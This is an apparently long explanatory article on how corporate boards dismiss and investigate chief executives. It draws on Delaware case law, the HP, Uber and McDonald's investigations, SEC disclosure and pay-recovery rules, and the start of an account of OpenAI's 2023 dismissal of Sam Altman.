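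Demoulas argued that the directors had relied on hearsay and should have investigated before they suspended him. Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery rejected both arguments. He wrote that the rules of evidence do not apply in a boardroom and that how much to find out before acting is a business judgment. Demoulas had to prove that at least two of the three directors were conflicted, careless or acting in bad faith. Bad faith means intentionally serving some purpose other than the company's interests, and acting out of revenge or envy would count. Laster found that Demoulas was a good operator and that the directors had not removed him over business problems, but he still ruled for the directors because they sincerely believed they were protecting the company.

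Marsh's board could therefore dismiss her for a lie, for a careless mistake, or because it could not tell which had happened and no longer trusted her. Her state of mind would not affect the validity of the decision, but she might win a challenge based on the directors' motives if she could show that most of them had used the email as a pretext to install a friend as her successor.

The chief executive would lose her job but normally keep whatever severance her contract promised. She would also still be a director, because a Delaware board generally cannot remove its own members. Many employment contracts therefore oblige a dismissed chief executive to resign from the board.

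The legal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough in practice. An earlier Market Basket board had dismissed Demoulas in 2014, partly for failing to give it information. Employees walked out, customers stayed away, and the company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Within months, the relatives behind the dismissal agreed to sell their shares for $1.6 billion, and Demoulas returned as chief executive.

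### Dismissal for cause

Whether the company can also withhold severance depends on the employment contract, which normally lists what counts as cause. Typical grounds are fraud, a serious crime, willful misconduct and a material breach of the contract. Some contracts give the executive a month or so to correct a breach. Some also require the board, before it votes, to give written reasons and let the executive answer them with a lawyer present.

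If a dismissed executive sues for the money, the company usually has to prove that it had cause. Many contracts count an act as willful only if the executive acted in bad faith, without reasonably believing the act served the company. Marsh's misreading of an email would almost certainly not qualify. A deliberate lie probably would, although she might say the panel's chair had told her the other two approvals were a formality. The company would then have to persuade a judge or arbitrator that she was lying about that too.

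A chief executive who leaves for cause often forfeits unvested shares as well as severance pay. But a board with good evidence of misconduct may still choose to pay. Market Basket's investigators found in a 36-page report that Demoulas was not credible and had at least condoned a plan to cripple the company if he was dismissed. Laster thought that his conduct after the suspension had given the board "ample cause". The directors nevertheless dismissed him without cause, so they did not have to prove any of this to keep him out. When a company announces a dismissal "without cause", outsiders therefore learn little about what the board thinks the chief executive did.

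### When investors hear the same falsehood

A lie told only to directors is not normally securities fraud, because they are not deciding whether to buy or sell shares. That changes if the chief executive tells investors the same thing while the company is raising money. The main federal anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers private companies as well as listed ones.

Investors who sue under it must prove that Marsh made a false or misleading statement about a material fact, that they relied on the statement and that it caused their loss. They must also show that she intended to deceive them or, in most courts, that she was extremely reckless. A careless misreading would not be enough. Before they can demand the company's documents, they need specific facts that strongly suggest intent or extreme recklessness. If they won, both Marsh and the company could owe damages. The Securities and Exchange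 Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, can also seek fines and a ban on her serving as an officer of a listed company, and it does not have to show that anyone relied on the statement. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges over willful violations.

Carelessness matters more when a company sells shares to the public. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement, which describes the company to them, without proving anyone's state of mind. The company has almost no defense. Its directors, and the officers who signed the statement, can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe it was true. If Marsh's claim about the panel went into the registration statement, the directors she deceived would have to show why they believed her, and a director who had never asked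 for the panel's report might struggle to do so.

A fact can be material to a board without being material to investors. Directors deciding whether to release two features need to know that the panel has not approved them. Investors may not care unless the features are important to the company's revenue or the false claim hides a serious danger. But directors who learn the truth and let the company keep repeating the claim take on a risk of their own, because they can no longer say they were deceived.

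### Calling the meeting

A board must follow the correct procedure to dismiss a chief executive, even when it has good reason to do so. It normally acts by voting at a meeting with a quorum, which Marsh does not have to attend if enough other directors do. The directors can also act in writing without a meeting, but only if they all consent, so Marsh could block this by refusing to sign.

Directors need no notice of a regular meeting, which takes place at a time the board has already set, and no advance agenda unless the company's rules require one. Every director must receive notice of a special meeting, which is called between the regular ones. Whether a meeting was regular or special can decide a case. In *Ghatty v. Mudili* (2025), Vice Chancellor Will held that a board meeting at the technology company Altumind was special because the company's president had called it himself and the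 board, which had not met in the company's three years, had no schedule of regular meetings.

A board can also give the job to a committee, as Market Basket's did. The three outside directors formed an executive committee without Demoulas or his remaining ally on the board, and the committee voted for the suspension.

A chief executive's dismissal can be invalid if directors agree on it without holding a board meeting. In 2007 three independent directors of U.S. Energy Systems agreed privately to dismiss its chief executive, Fogel. They told him shortly before a scheduled board meeting, and he disputed their power to dismiss him and left. One of them telephoned him that evening to say he was dismissed. After a trial, the Court of Chancery found that the board had not held a meeting on the dismissal. Fogel was therefore still chief executive when he later called a shareholder meeting, and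 the court ordered the company to hold one, according to the opinion on Justia.

### Boards that surprise their chief executive

Directors who plan to dismiss a colleague often want to keep the plan secret, and Delaware judges have disagreed for more than thirty years about how much they may conceal. The Delaware Court of Chancery reviews the whole line of cases in its Demoulas ruling.

In *Koch v. Stearn* (1992), a company was running out of money and its chief executive, Stearn, held most of the votes. Another director called a special meeting about its "dire financial condition" and sent the other directors, but not Stearn, draft resolutions dismissing him. The judge held that the directors had tricked Stearn into attending. If they had warned him, he could have used his votes to replace a director and save his job.

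In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), the chief executive, Adlerstein, had founded SpectruMedix and controlled over 70% of its votes. An internal investigation had found him guilty of sexual harassment and less than candid with the investigators. The company also could not pay its staff. The other two directors secretly arranged for an investor to put in money and take control. At a board meeting, they gave Adlerstein the terms, outvoted him and dismissed him as chief executive. The judge accepted that they had acted in good faith, and that neither a director nor a large shareholder would ordinarily have a right to advance notice of such a plan. He still reversed their decisions, because they had kept Adlerstein uninformed to stop him from removing them first.

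These rulings gave a controlling founder a chance to defeat the board before it could act. In the Fogel case, a judge gave similar protection to a chief executive who was not a controlling shareholder, reasoning that he could have called a shareholder meeting if he had been warned.

The Delaware Supreme Court narrowed this protection in 2014. Eldon Klaassen had founded Allegro, a software company, and held most of its common stock. The company was missing its targets, and some directors were frustrated that he did not give the board accurate information. The other four directors agreed to replace him at the next regular meeting and did not tell him, because he still had access to Allegro's bank accounts, intellectual property and employees. One of them emailed him a false reason for bringing the company's lawyer to the meeting. In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation*, Justice Jacobs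 (2014) held that the directors did not have to warn him, since a regular meeting needs no agenda. Jacobs added that Delaware's courts "do not approve the use of deception", but did not decide whether the email was improper.

In *OptimisCorp v. Waite* (2016), the Delaware Supreme Court was more sympathetic to directors taken by surprise. OptimisCorp's chief executive, Alan Morelli, had a contractual right to name most of its board. After an investigation found that he had sexually harassed someone, the directors called a special meeting, dismissed him and tried to take away that right. A lower court refused to treat him as a "super-director" entitled to extra warning. The Supreme Court upheld the result because he had been back in office within five weeks and had proved no further loss. But Chief Justice Strine wrote that the court did not want to encourage "Pearl Harbor-like plans" by board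 factions, and that the central question was whether all directors should get fair and non-misleading notice of a special meeting's agenda.

In *Bäcker v. Palisades Growth Capital II, LP* (2021), Alex Bäcker, a founder of QLess, which makes software for virtual queues, had lost his position as chief executive. When another director resigned, Bäcker and his father suddenly had a majority on the board. They let a remaining director think that the next regular meeting would go as planned, and his attendance gave them a quorum. They then dismissed the new chief executive and reinstated Bäcker. The Supreme Court upheld a ruling that undid these actions. According to Hill and Turner (2021), the trial judge wrote that courts would intervene only over some "affirmative deception", and that an objection to mere secrecy would have been weaker.

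Two judges of the same court have since treated these cases differently. At Altumind, the notice of a special meeting proposed a bigger role for one executive, Naderi, but three of the five directors then voted to dismiss him and a co-chief executive, Mudili. One of the judges, Will, reinstated both men in October 2025, citing *Koch* and *Adlerstein*, although the notice satisfied the bylaws and the two men could not have won the vote. Six months later, the other judge, Laster, wrote in the Demoulas case that *Koch*, *Adlerstein* and two similar rulings were wrong and should be treated as overruled.

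Laster also thinks that leaving a planned dismissal off a special meeting's agenda can be trickery, so the judges disagree mainly over whether those older cases are still good law. That question matters most to a chief executive who could replace the directors if warned.

Marsh's board could dismiss her at its regular quarterly meeting without warning, as long as nobody misled her about what would happen there. If it called a special meeting, the notice should mention a possible vote to remove her. Describing the purpose as "a discussion of safety approvals" would be risky, because Will held that a notice about an officer's performance does not give fair notice of a vote to remove that officer.

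### Void and voidable decisions

If a board breaks these rules, its decision may be void or only voidable. A void decision has no legal force, and nobody can repair it later. A voidable decision stands unless someone with a valid objection gets a court to set it aside, and that person can lose the right to object by behaving badly or appearing to accept the decision.

*Koch* and *Fogel* had described decisions reached through deception as void. Jacobs overruled them on this point, holding that deceiving a director is a breach of fairness, which makes the resulting decision voidable. Klaassen lost because someone who has accepted a voidable decision cannot then challenge it. After his dismissal he helped his successor settle in, negotiated a consulting agreement and signed a document that treated the successor as chief executive. He did not sue until seven months after the meeting. The court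 held that he had accepted his removal, whatever he privately intended.

The law is less clear when a board ignores its own bylaws, for example by giving one day's notice of a special meeting when the bylaws require three. In the *Klaassen* case, the lower court treated decisions made in breach of the bylaws as void, and the Supreme Court declined to say whether that was right. In footnotes to the Demoulas ruling, Laster calls even some decisions made without proper notice voidable "in modern parlance".

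A chief executive who thinks the board tricked her should therefore object at once and be careful about helping with the handover. Even then, her reinstatement may not last. If a court reinstated Marsh because a director had lied about the agenda, the same majority could call a proper meeting and dismiss her again. She could prevent that if she had enough votes to replace the directors first, which is why founders with voting control have brought so many of these cases.

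### What a director under investigation may see

Because Marsh is a director, she has a strong claim to the company's information even while the board investigates her. The Delaware Supreme Court noted in *OptimisCorp* that directors ordinarily have a right to whatever information their colleagues receive. They can also inspect the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and can do so much more easily than shareholders. If the company refuses, it has to show that the purpose is improper.

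*Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) applied this to legal advice. Jason Kalisman, a director of Morgans Hotel Group, opposed its plan to restructure its finances and wanted documents that the company said were confidential communications with its lawyers. The Court of Chancery explained that a company generally cannot keep its lawyers' advice from a director who was serving when they gave it, because the directors are the lawyers' joint clients. In a related suit the following month, the court temporarily stopped Morgans from carrying out the plan, partly because of inadequate notice.

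The court recognised three exceptions:

- the director agreed in advance to a limit on access
- the board openly formed a special committee, which can hire its own lawyers and keep their advice to itself
- the director and the company were already so clearly in conflict that the director could not reasonably expect the company's lawyers to be acting for him

Marsh's board should therefore tell her that it is forming a committee and let the committee hire a separate law firm. The committee could then withhold interview notes and legal advice from her, though she would normally still get ordinary board papers, such as the company's accounts. If directors instead spent a month quietly asking the company's usual lawyers how to dismiss her, she might later have a right to read their emails with those lawyers.

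A board can also exclude a director who is not under investigation. Market Basket's directors kept Demoulas's ally, Bill Shea, off their executive committee because they thought he would pass information on. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that this was a rational reason and that it still applied when he left the board. Laster warned, however, that an excluded director could have a strong case if a committee took over the board's work for a long time, especially if the reason for the exclusion no longer applied.

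### Should the chief executive get a hearing first?

Delaware law does not require a board to hear from its chief executive before dismissing her, though there is a reasonable case that it should. A contract or the company's own rules may require it.

Documents often cannot show whether a false statement was a lie. The panel's email might say that one feature was approved, while its chair had told Marsh in the corridor that the other two were fine. If the directors never ask Marsh, they may dismiss an honest person for someone else's mistake. Their informants may also have their own motives, such as wanting her job. Delaware's rules on notice rest on a similar idea. Since at least 1915, its courts have reasoned that an absent director might have changed the others' minds. A dismissal for dishonesty can also end a career, so it is more serious than an ordinary disagreement about strategy.

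One argument against making boards prove a specific falsehood before they remove a chief executive is that directors depend on her for most of what they know. They cannot do their jobs if they no longer believe her, even if no court would find that she lied. Such a rule would also favor the executives who hide things best. Delay can be dangerous too. Allegro's directors worried about bank accounts and source code, and the chief executive of an AI company might have access to much more valuable things. Lawyers would also argue about whether each hearing had been fair, and the company might have no settled leader in the meantime.

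A paid suspension is a compromise with drawbacks, as Market Basket's experience shows. Over three months, the investigators had time to interview Demoulas and 23 other current and former employees. During the same period, his spokesperson campaigned publicly for his return, strangers sent the directors death threats, and two of his suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company sites to rally employees.

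The law seems right not to require a hearing. A legal right to one would most help executives who would use the time to fight, and courts can already intervene when directors act in bad faith. But most boards have little to lose by asking the executive for an explanation before they vote. Marsh's directors could get the panel's email, call its chair and then ask Marsh why she said three, all in one afternoon. If they still could not tell whether she had lied, they could dismiss her and say only that they had lost confidence in her, which they would know to be true.

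## How boards investigated chief executives at HP, Uber and McDonald's

Directors can settle some questions in an afternoon, such as which features a safety panel approved. Allegations of harassment, false expenses or repeated lying take longer to resolve because the evidence is spread among many people, most of whom work for the accused executive. Boards therefore usually hire a law firm to investigate. Company law does not set a procedure, so directors rely on lawyers' advice and on what went wrong at other companies.

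Three well-documented investigations took place at the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP) in 2010, the ride-hailing company Uber in 2017, and McDonald's from 2019. The three companies' boards had to make many of the same choices that later came up in WilmerHale's review at OpenAI and Wachtell's investigation at Nvidia.

### From the allegation to the announcement

Suppose an engineer sends a letter alleging that Marsh, the imaginary chief executive who told her board that the panel had approved three features, has misreported many such decisions and demoted people who objected. The letter has to reach directors who do not depend on Marsh, and it may not reach them if it goes to the head of human resources, who reports to her. After investigating Uber, Covington & Burling (2017) suggested giving compliance staff or internal auditors a direct line to the board's audit committee so they could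 raise serious complaints without going through the chief executive.

The directors then decide which of them can take part. Marsh cannot, and a director who invests with her or might be a witness should not. The decision is harder when the complaint suggests that the whole board ignored warnings, because every director would then benefit from a finding that Marsh had fooled them. Each director can at least list any ties to her in writing. Otherwise, a judge may find the ties later, as happened with the two Stanford professors on Oracle's committee.

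If a special committee is to run the investigation, the board should give it a written mandate that states what it may investigate, whether it can hire its own advisers and see any document it wants, and whether it decides the outcome or only recommends one. The mandate should start narrow but let the committee follow new evidence. If the committee could look only at what Marsh said about three features, it might have to ignore the demotions, but if it had to examine the company's whole culture, it could spend months without reaching a conclusion about her.

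Spector, Bell and Gartland (2020), in *McDonald's Clawback Suit Against Former CEO*, advise boards to consider hiring outside lawyers, who can be more objective and help protect the board's decision against shareholder challenges. The company's regular law firm is usually a poor choice because it takes instructions from management and wants to keep the company's business. A new firm has less business at stake, although it may also hope for more work from the same directors.

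The lawyers' first job is to preserve evidence. The company has to suspend automatic deletion and copy mailboxes, chat logs and phones, preferably before Marsh knows about the complaint. Spector and colleagues say that an investigation should consider all available relevant evidence. Copying only Marsh's phone would miss anything she had already deleted from it.

Meanwhile, the board has to decide whether Marsh stays in her job. If she does, she still sets the pay of people who have to give evidence about her. If she goes on leave, employees and investors will guess why, and her supporters will have time to organise, as Demoulas's did at Market Basket. The board could also keep her in her job but take over decisions about witnesses' pay and forbid her to discuss the matter with them, though it would struggle to enforce that ban.

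Investigators usually read the documents first and interview the chief executive late, so that they can ask about contradictions. They start each employee interview by explaining that they represent the company and that it may pass on what the employee says. Nobody testifies under oath, and former employees can refuse to talk. Current employees generally have to cooperate or risk their jobs, but they may say little if they expect the chief executive to stay.

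At the end of the investigation, the lawyers tell the committee what they found, how good the evidence is and which rules the chief executive broke. The directors then decide what to do. If they hear only the conclusions, they are again relying on somebody else's summary, which is how they got into difficulty with Marsh. They should also ask what the investigators did not search and whom they did not interview, because evidence that emerges after the company announces the result can make the announcement look foolish or misleading.

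### Why boards rarely publish the report

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal investigation. It does not cover the underlying facts. A court could order Marsh's company to produce a false email she had sent, but normally not the lawyers' memo about it. A separate rule, work product protection, covers material that lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

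Privilege belongs to the client, so the company or its committee can waive it. Disclosing a report may do that, and opponents may then argue that the waiver also covers the interview notes behind the report. Marsh could use those notes in a suit over her severance, and shareholders could use them against the directors. Many boards therefore publish a short summary or nothing.

Some lawyers deliver their findings orally, which leaves no report for anyone to leak or demand. But this doesn't always protect the lawyers' other records. In *SEC v. Herrera* (2017), a federal magistrate judge held that a law firm had given up protection for its interview notes by describing them orally to the SEC. An oral report also makes the board's job harder, because directors cannot reread it and may remember it differently, and anyone who joins the board later has to rely on their recollections.

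Boards have other good reasons to keep a report secret, such as protecting witnesses and avoiding libel suits. But privilege allows a company to withhold a report without requiring it to, so a board that cites privilege is still choosing to withhold the report.

### Hewlett-Packard, 2010

On 24 June 2010 Mark Hurd, HP's chief executive, received a letter from a lawyer for Jodie Fisher, a former marketing contractor. Fisher accused him of sexual harassment, falsifying expense reports and telling her about a confidential multibillion-dollar acquisition before HP announced it. Parsons (2012) describes what followed in *Zucker v. Andreessen*, a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling on whether to dismiss a shareholder's suit, but he took most of his facts from the complaint.

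HP's board began an investigation immediately and used Covington & Burling, the firm that Uber later hired. HP's general counsel's office also took part, according to eWeek's *HP CEO Mark Hurd Resigns Following Harassment Investigation*. The office's involvement was a weakness because a general counsel normally reports to the chief executive.

The investigators found that Hurd had not violated HP's sexual harassment policy, but that he had broken its standards of business conduct by filing inaccurate expense reports to conceal a close personal relationship with Fisher. HP said that Fisher had sometimes received money without a legitimate business purpose. Channel Insider's *HP Sexual Harassment Probe Leads to Surprise Resignation of CEO Mark Hurd* cites a Reuters source who put the disputed expenses at no more than $20,000. Michael Holston, HP's general counsel, told reporters that the problem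 was "the systematic pattern", not the amount, and that it concerned Hurd's "integrity and credibility".

Hurd therefore lost his job over the expenses and the concealment. The investigation found that he had not broken HP's harassment policy, but that does not mean that Fisher made up the accusation that prompted it. *HP CEO Mark Hurd steps down amid sexual harassment claims* (Weintraub, 2010) reports that the interim chief executive went further than the finding and told employees that the harassment charges were unfounded. Hurd settled privately with Fisher on 5 August, and she then wrote that her lawyer's letter had contained inaccuracies, without saying which.

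Two directors opposed dismissing Hurd when the board considered it on 4 August. On 6 August, six weeks after the letter arrived, the board voted unanimously to dismiss him. HP announced the dismissal as a resignation, which The Christian Science Monitor reported that day in *HP CEO Mark Hurd resigns*. His employment contract had expired in 2009 and HP owed him no severance, but the board gave him a package that the shareholder valued at more than $40 million.

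Parsons dismissed the suit over this payment in June 2012. The shareholder had conceded that the directors were independent of Hurd, and Parsons thought they could have had sensible reasons to pay. Hurd might have fought a dismissal for cause, and the two reluctant directors might have agreed to dismiss him only because he was being paid. A month after leaving HP, Hurd joined Oracle, a competitor. HP sued him the next day, and within two weeks he gave up some of his stock awards to settle.

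Investors who sued HP for securities fraud also lost. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that a chief executive's violation of an ethics code he had publicly praised did not by itself give investors a fraud claim (*Retail Wholesale Union v. Hewlett-Packard Co*, Justia). Benesch, a law firm, writes that Hurd lied to the board and the investigators, but no court tested that allegation at trial.

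### Espinoza and the unpublished report

Another HP shareholder, Ernesto Espinoza, wanted to know why the directors had paid Hurd instead of dismissing him for cause. He requested Covington's interim report under section 220, which lets shareholders inspect company records. HP gave him many other documents but withheld the report, and the Court of Chancery held that it was privileged.

In November 2011, Delaware's Supreme Court also ruled against him, but for a different reason. *Espinoza v. Hewlett-Packard Company*, by Potter Anderson & Corroon, which represented HP, explains the ruling. A shareholder can inspect only documents essential to the purpose of the request, meaning those that address the central question and contain important information not available elsewhere. HP told the court that the report did not discuss whether the board had cause to dismiss Hurd. The judges concluded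 that the report was not essential, so they did not have to decide whether it was privileged.

Neither court read the report. Delaware Litigation, a law blog, points out that the Supreme Court relied largely on HP's description of it. According to a Widener Law post, the decision was very narrow, and the court might have ruled differently if the report had directly addressed dismissal for cause. If so, boards have an incentive to leave the hardest question their directors faced out of a report, because that makes the report easier to withhold.

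Espinoza did win a smaller dispute. Potter Anderson & Corroon's *Mark V. Hurd v. Ernesto Espinoza and Hewlett-Packard Co* reports that the Supreme Court refused to keep parts of the letter from Fisher's lawyer sealed.

Privilege is also weaker against a company's own shareholders than against outsiders. In 2014 the same court ordered Wal-Mart to give shareholders privileged documents about its handling of alleged bribery in Mexico, because they had shown good cause. But Delaware's 2025 legislation limited most shareholder requests to formal documents. A written report to the board might qualify if it informed a decision, whereas an oral report would leave little more than a brief mention in the minutes.

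### Uber, 2017

On 19 February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published a blog post alleging harassment, discrimination and retaliation at the company. The next day Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US Attorney General, and Tammy Albarrán, both partners at the law firm Covington, to investigate. The board did not create a special committee to supervise them until 1 March, nine days after they were hired.

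The committee asked Covington to examine the workplace in light of Fowler's allegations, judge whether Uber's policies could prevent and deal with such conduct, and recommend how to make the company more diverse and inclusive. The mandate did not cover whether Travis Kalanick, the co-founder and chief executive, should keep his job. A second law firm, Perkins Coie, separately investigated 215 individual complaints, and Uber dismissed more than twenty people.

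Splitting the work between two firms was reasonable, since a firm working through hundreds of personnel complaints has little time to study how a company is run. But neither firm was responsible for combining all the evidence and deciding what it showed about Kalanick.

Covington's lawyers conducted more than 200 interviews and searched databases containing over 3 million documents. With a consulting firm, they also ran anonymous online focus groups, which may have helped employees who were afraid to be interviewed speak up. The directors discussed the conclusions for several days and unanimously adopted every recommendation on 11 June, sixteen weeks after Fowler's post. Employees saw the recommendations two days later, according to Uber's *Statement on Covington & Burling Recommendations* (2017).

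Covington's first recommendation was that the board consider giving some of Kalanick's responsibilities to other executives. The firm also proposed a chief operating officer who would be his full partner, more independent directors, and an independent chair. Other recommendations were much more basic, such as requiring employees at every level to submit receipts for expenses.

Uber published the thirteen pages of recommendations but not the report, saying it had to protect employees who had complained, according to CFJC Today's *Uber recommendations show company was 'out of control'*. That is a good reason to withhold names and some details, but a weaker one for withholding every finding about the chief executive. Readers had to guess from the recommendations what the investigators thought he had done.

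Kalanick took a leave of absence. Reuters' *Uber's Open COO Job in the Spotlight Amid Leadership Void* (2017) described leadership gaps that extended up to the board. The directors had adopted a plan for a company that Kalanick would still lead. Nine days later, on 20 June, and a week after Uber published the recommendations, five major investors demanded his resignation. He agreed but kept his board seat.

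### McDonald's, 2019 to 2023

On 16 October 2019 McDonald's learned of an allegation that Steve Easterbrook, its chief executive, was having a relationship with an employee. Company rules barred him from such relationships with subordinates because they were in his reporting line. According to the complaint attached to the company's *Form 8-K* (2020), the independent directors met immediately and hired outside lawyers. The employee described a consensual relationship of a few weeks that consisted of texts and video calls. Easterbrook confirmed this and denied having a sexual relationship with any other employee.

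The lawyers searched the photos, videos and text messages on his company phone and found nothing to contradict him. On 26 October, ten days after the allegation, they reported to the independent directors, who decided to dismiss him.

The directors then discussed whether they had cause to dismiss him. According to the complaint, they would have had to prove "dishonesty, fraud, illegality or moral turpitude", and they doubted that a consensual relationship by phone qualified. They also wanted to avoid a long dispute. So they dismissed him without cause and let him keep severance worth more than $40 million.

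The directors had a better argument for dismissing Easterbrook for cause than McDonald's suggested in its complaint, though they might still have lost in court. The complaint quotes a definition of cause that includes any "serious, reckless or material violation" of the company's conduct standards, and the directors had just decided that Easterbrook's violation made him unfit to remain chief executive.

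In July 2020 an anonymous report accused Easterbrook of having a sexual relationship with a second employee. This time investigators searched his email account on the company's servers and found dozens of explicit photographs and videos that he had sent to his personal account, including pictures of three employees from the year before his dismissal. He had also approved a stock grant worth hundreds of thousands of dollars for one of them within days of a sexual encounter. He had deleted the emails from his phone, apparently without realising that copies remained on the servers.

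The company had that evidence throughout the first investigation. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *McDonald's sues former CEO, accusing him of lying and fraud* reports that the lawyers had looked only at messages on the phone. The need to act quickly does not fully excuse this, since searching one mailbox takes only days, and the board was about to pay out $40 million partly because it believed his denial.

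McDonald's sued Easterbrook on 10 August 2020 for fraud and breach of his duties. In the separation agreement, he had given up his claims against the company, but it had kept its claims against him. The severance plan also let the company demand the money back if it decided "at any time" that he had given cause for dismissal.

McDonald's and Easterbrook settled in December 2021. Easterbrook apologised and returned shares and cash worth more than $105 million, according to McDonald's (2021). The sum exceeded the original estimate, probably because McDonald's shares had risen. No court ruled on the company's allegations. Shareholders had also sued for the board's files on the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Law's *McDonald's Holders Demand Files on CEO's Ouster Over Affairs* (2021). The oversight rulings about the company's directors and its former head of human resources followed in 2023.

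### What a company must tell investors

A listed US company must report its chief executive's departure within four business days on Form 8-K, which companies use to disclose important events. It must say whether the person resigned, retired or was dismissed, but it need not explain why. Any reason it gives must not mislead investors. The company must, however, describe the circumstances if a director leaves over a disagreement about how it operates, or if shareholders remove a director for cause.

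A private company such as OpenAI does not have to file a Form 8-K, but it still must not deceive people who buy its shares.

Listed companies must also explain their top executives' pay each year, including the main factors behind any severance agreement. In January 2023 the SEC (2023) found that McDonald's had broken this rule. The company had told investors that Easterbrook's dismissal was without cause, but not that the board had used its discretion to treat it that way. That decision let him keep share awards he would otherwise have lost. The SEC did not fine McDonald's, because the company had cooperated and recovered the money. The SEC also found that Easterbrook had misled investors by concealing his conduct from the investigators. He agreed to pay $400,000 and to a five-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. Neither he nor the company admitted the findings.

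Two SEC commissioners, Peirce and Uyeda (2023), objected to the charge against McDonald's in *Statement Regarding In the Matter of Stephen J. Easterbrook and McDonald's Corporation*. They called the company the victim of Easterbrook's deception and said that the SEC had never read the rule this way. They worried that companies would have to publish their reasons for every choice between dismissal with and without cause. They were right that the SEC should have announced a new reading before enforcing it. But shareholders had a strong interest in knowing that the directors had made a choice worth tens of millions of dollars to a man they had dismissed for misconduct. McDonald's settled, so no court has tested the SEC's reading.

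### Recovering pay

US law has two main rules on recovering executives' pay, and neither would have helped McDonald's because both apply only when a company corrects its accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the SEC can make a chief executive repay a year's bonuses and profits from share sales if misconduct forced the correction. Since late 2023, listed companies have also needed a policy for recovering incentive pay that executives received because of accounting errors, whoever was at fault. That rule covers the three financial years before the correction.

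Both rules apply only when a company's accounts are wrong, and Easterbrook's lies did not affect McDonald's accounts. Marsh's false report about a safety panel probably wouldn't affect her company's accounts either. To recover her pay, the company would need a clause in her contract that allowed it or proof that she had obtained the money by fraud. Spector and colleagues therefore advise boards to review how their contracts and share plans define "cause" and when those documents let the company take money back.

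They also warn about legal fees. Company bylaws often promise to pay an officer's defense costs in advance, and a court held that Hertz, the car rental company, had to do so for former executives whose pay it was trying to recover. A thorough first investigation therefore looks cheap next to a lawsuit against a former chief executive, in which the company may pay both sides' legal fees for years, although it can sometimes reclaim the money if it wins.

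### Comparing the three investigations

| | HP | Uber | McDonald's (first inquiry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from allegation to board decision | 6 weeks | 16 weeks | 10 days |
| Who supervised | The board | A special committee | The independent directors |
| Known extent | Expenses and relationship with one contractor | Over 200 interviews, databases of 3 million documents | Interviews and a search of one phone |
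| What the company published | A summary of the findings | Recommendations only | A brief reason for the dismissal |
| Immediate result | Announced resignation, with severance | Leave, then resignation under pressure from investors | Dismissal without cause, with severance |

The questions a board asks and where investigators look for evidence seem to matter more than how long an investigation takes. The McDonald's inquiry was the fastest and missed the most important evidence. Uber's took far longer and had a much broader scope, but it left Kalanick's future unresolved because the board had not asked the investigators about it. HP's took six weeks and found the expense problem that led to Hurd losing his job.

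The boards' independence is harder to compare. McDonald's had independent directors and outside lawyers from the start but still accepted a false denial. At HP, even the shareholder who sued agreed that the directors were independent of Hurd. Uber's board had the clearest problem, since Covington recommended adding independent directors, and investors acted when the board did not. A board full of the chief executive's friends may not want a careful investigation, but independence does not guarantee one.

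All three companies commented publicly, but none published its investigators' full report. The public knows most about Easterbrook because McDonald's sued him and attached the complaint to a securities filing. The complaint is the company's case against him, so it presents the first inquiry favorably. Uber's recommendations were more useful to other boards but contained almost nothing about what Kalanick had done.

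These three cases are also not a random sample. They are well known because a famous chief executive left and, at HP and McDonald's, because people sued. An investigation that clears a chief executive usually leaves little public record, and one that does so wrongly may leave none. The cases therefore cannot show how often boards reach the right answer, or whether special committees and outside lawyers make that more likely. They also mostly concerned relationships, expenses and workplace conduct, where a photograph or a receipt can settle the matter. Investigators deciding whether a chief executive misled the board about an AI model's safety might find every relevant document and still disagree about what she believed.

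## OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman and the review that followed

Unlike HP, Uber and McDonald's, OpenAI decided what to do about its chief executive before investigating. Its board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed four days later to take him back. A new board then hired a law firm to establish what had happened.

### The directors and their reasons

A nonprofit with six directors controlled the company that employed OpenAI's staff. Three of the directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. OpenAI (2023) described those three as independent and noted that they held no equity in it.

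Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, question the directors' independence. Quora was developing Poe, a chatbot platform that arguably competed with ChatGPT. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about long-term risks from AI. Quora's work on Poe created an ordinary business conflict. The objection to effective altruism seems weaker, because a director who worries about AI's dangers is well suited to a nonprofit whose mission was to make AI benefit everyone.

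Sutskever and the three independent directors held four of the board's six votes, enough to dismiss Altman. Before OpenAI changed its structure in 2025, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, according to an analysis by David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Elon Musk, in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026).

Toner explained the four directors' reasons in a May 2024 podcast interview, which appears in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said that two executives told the directors in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman, and sent screenshots and documents to support this. Late that month, she said, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. He was unhappy about a paper she had co-written that seemed to favor Anthropic over OpenAI. The four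 directors talked for several weeks and told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

This is one participant's account, which she gave six months after the events and not under oath. Sworn testimony and a memo by Sutskever have since added detail.

### Friday to Tuesday

At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with all the directors except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. Brockman learned in a separate call shortly afterwards that he had lost his board seat, according to *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023). The board wanted him to stay on as president, but he resigned that day. Microsoft, which had committed as much as $13 billion to OpenAI, heard about the dismissal a minute before the public did.

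Brockman, who was still chairman and entitled to notice of a special meeting, was absent from the vote. If he had received no notice, he might have persuaded a court to set the vote aside, although the same four directors could then have voted again. The deal that ended the dispute made the issue moot.

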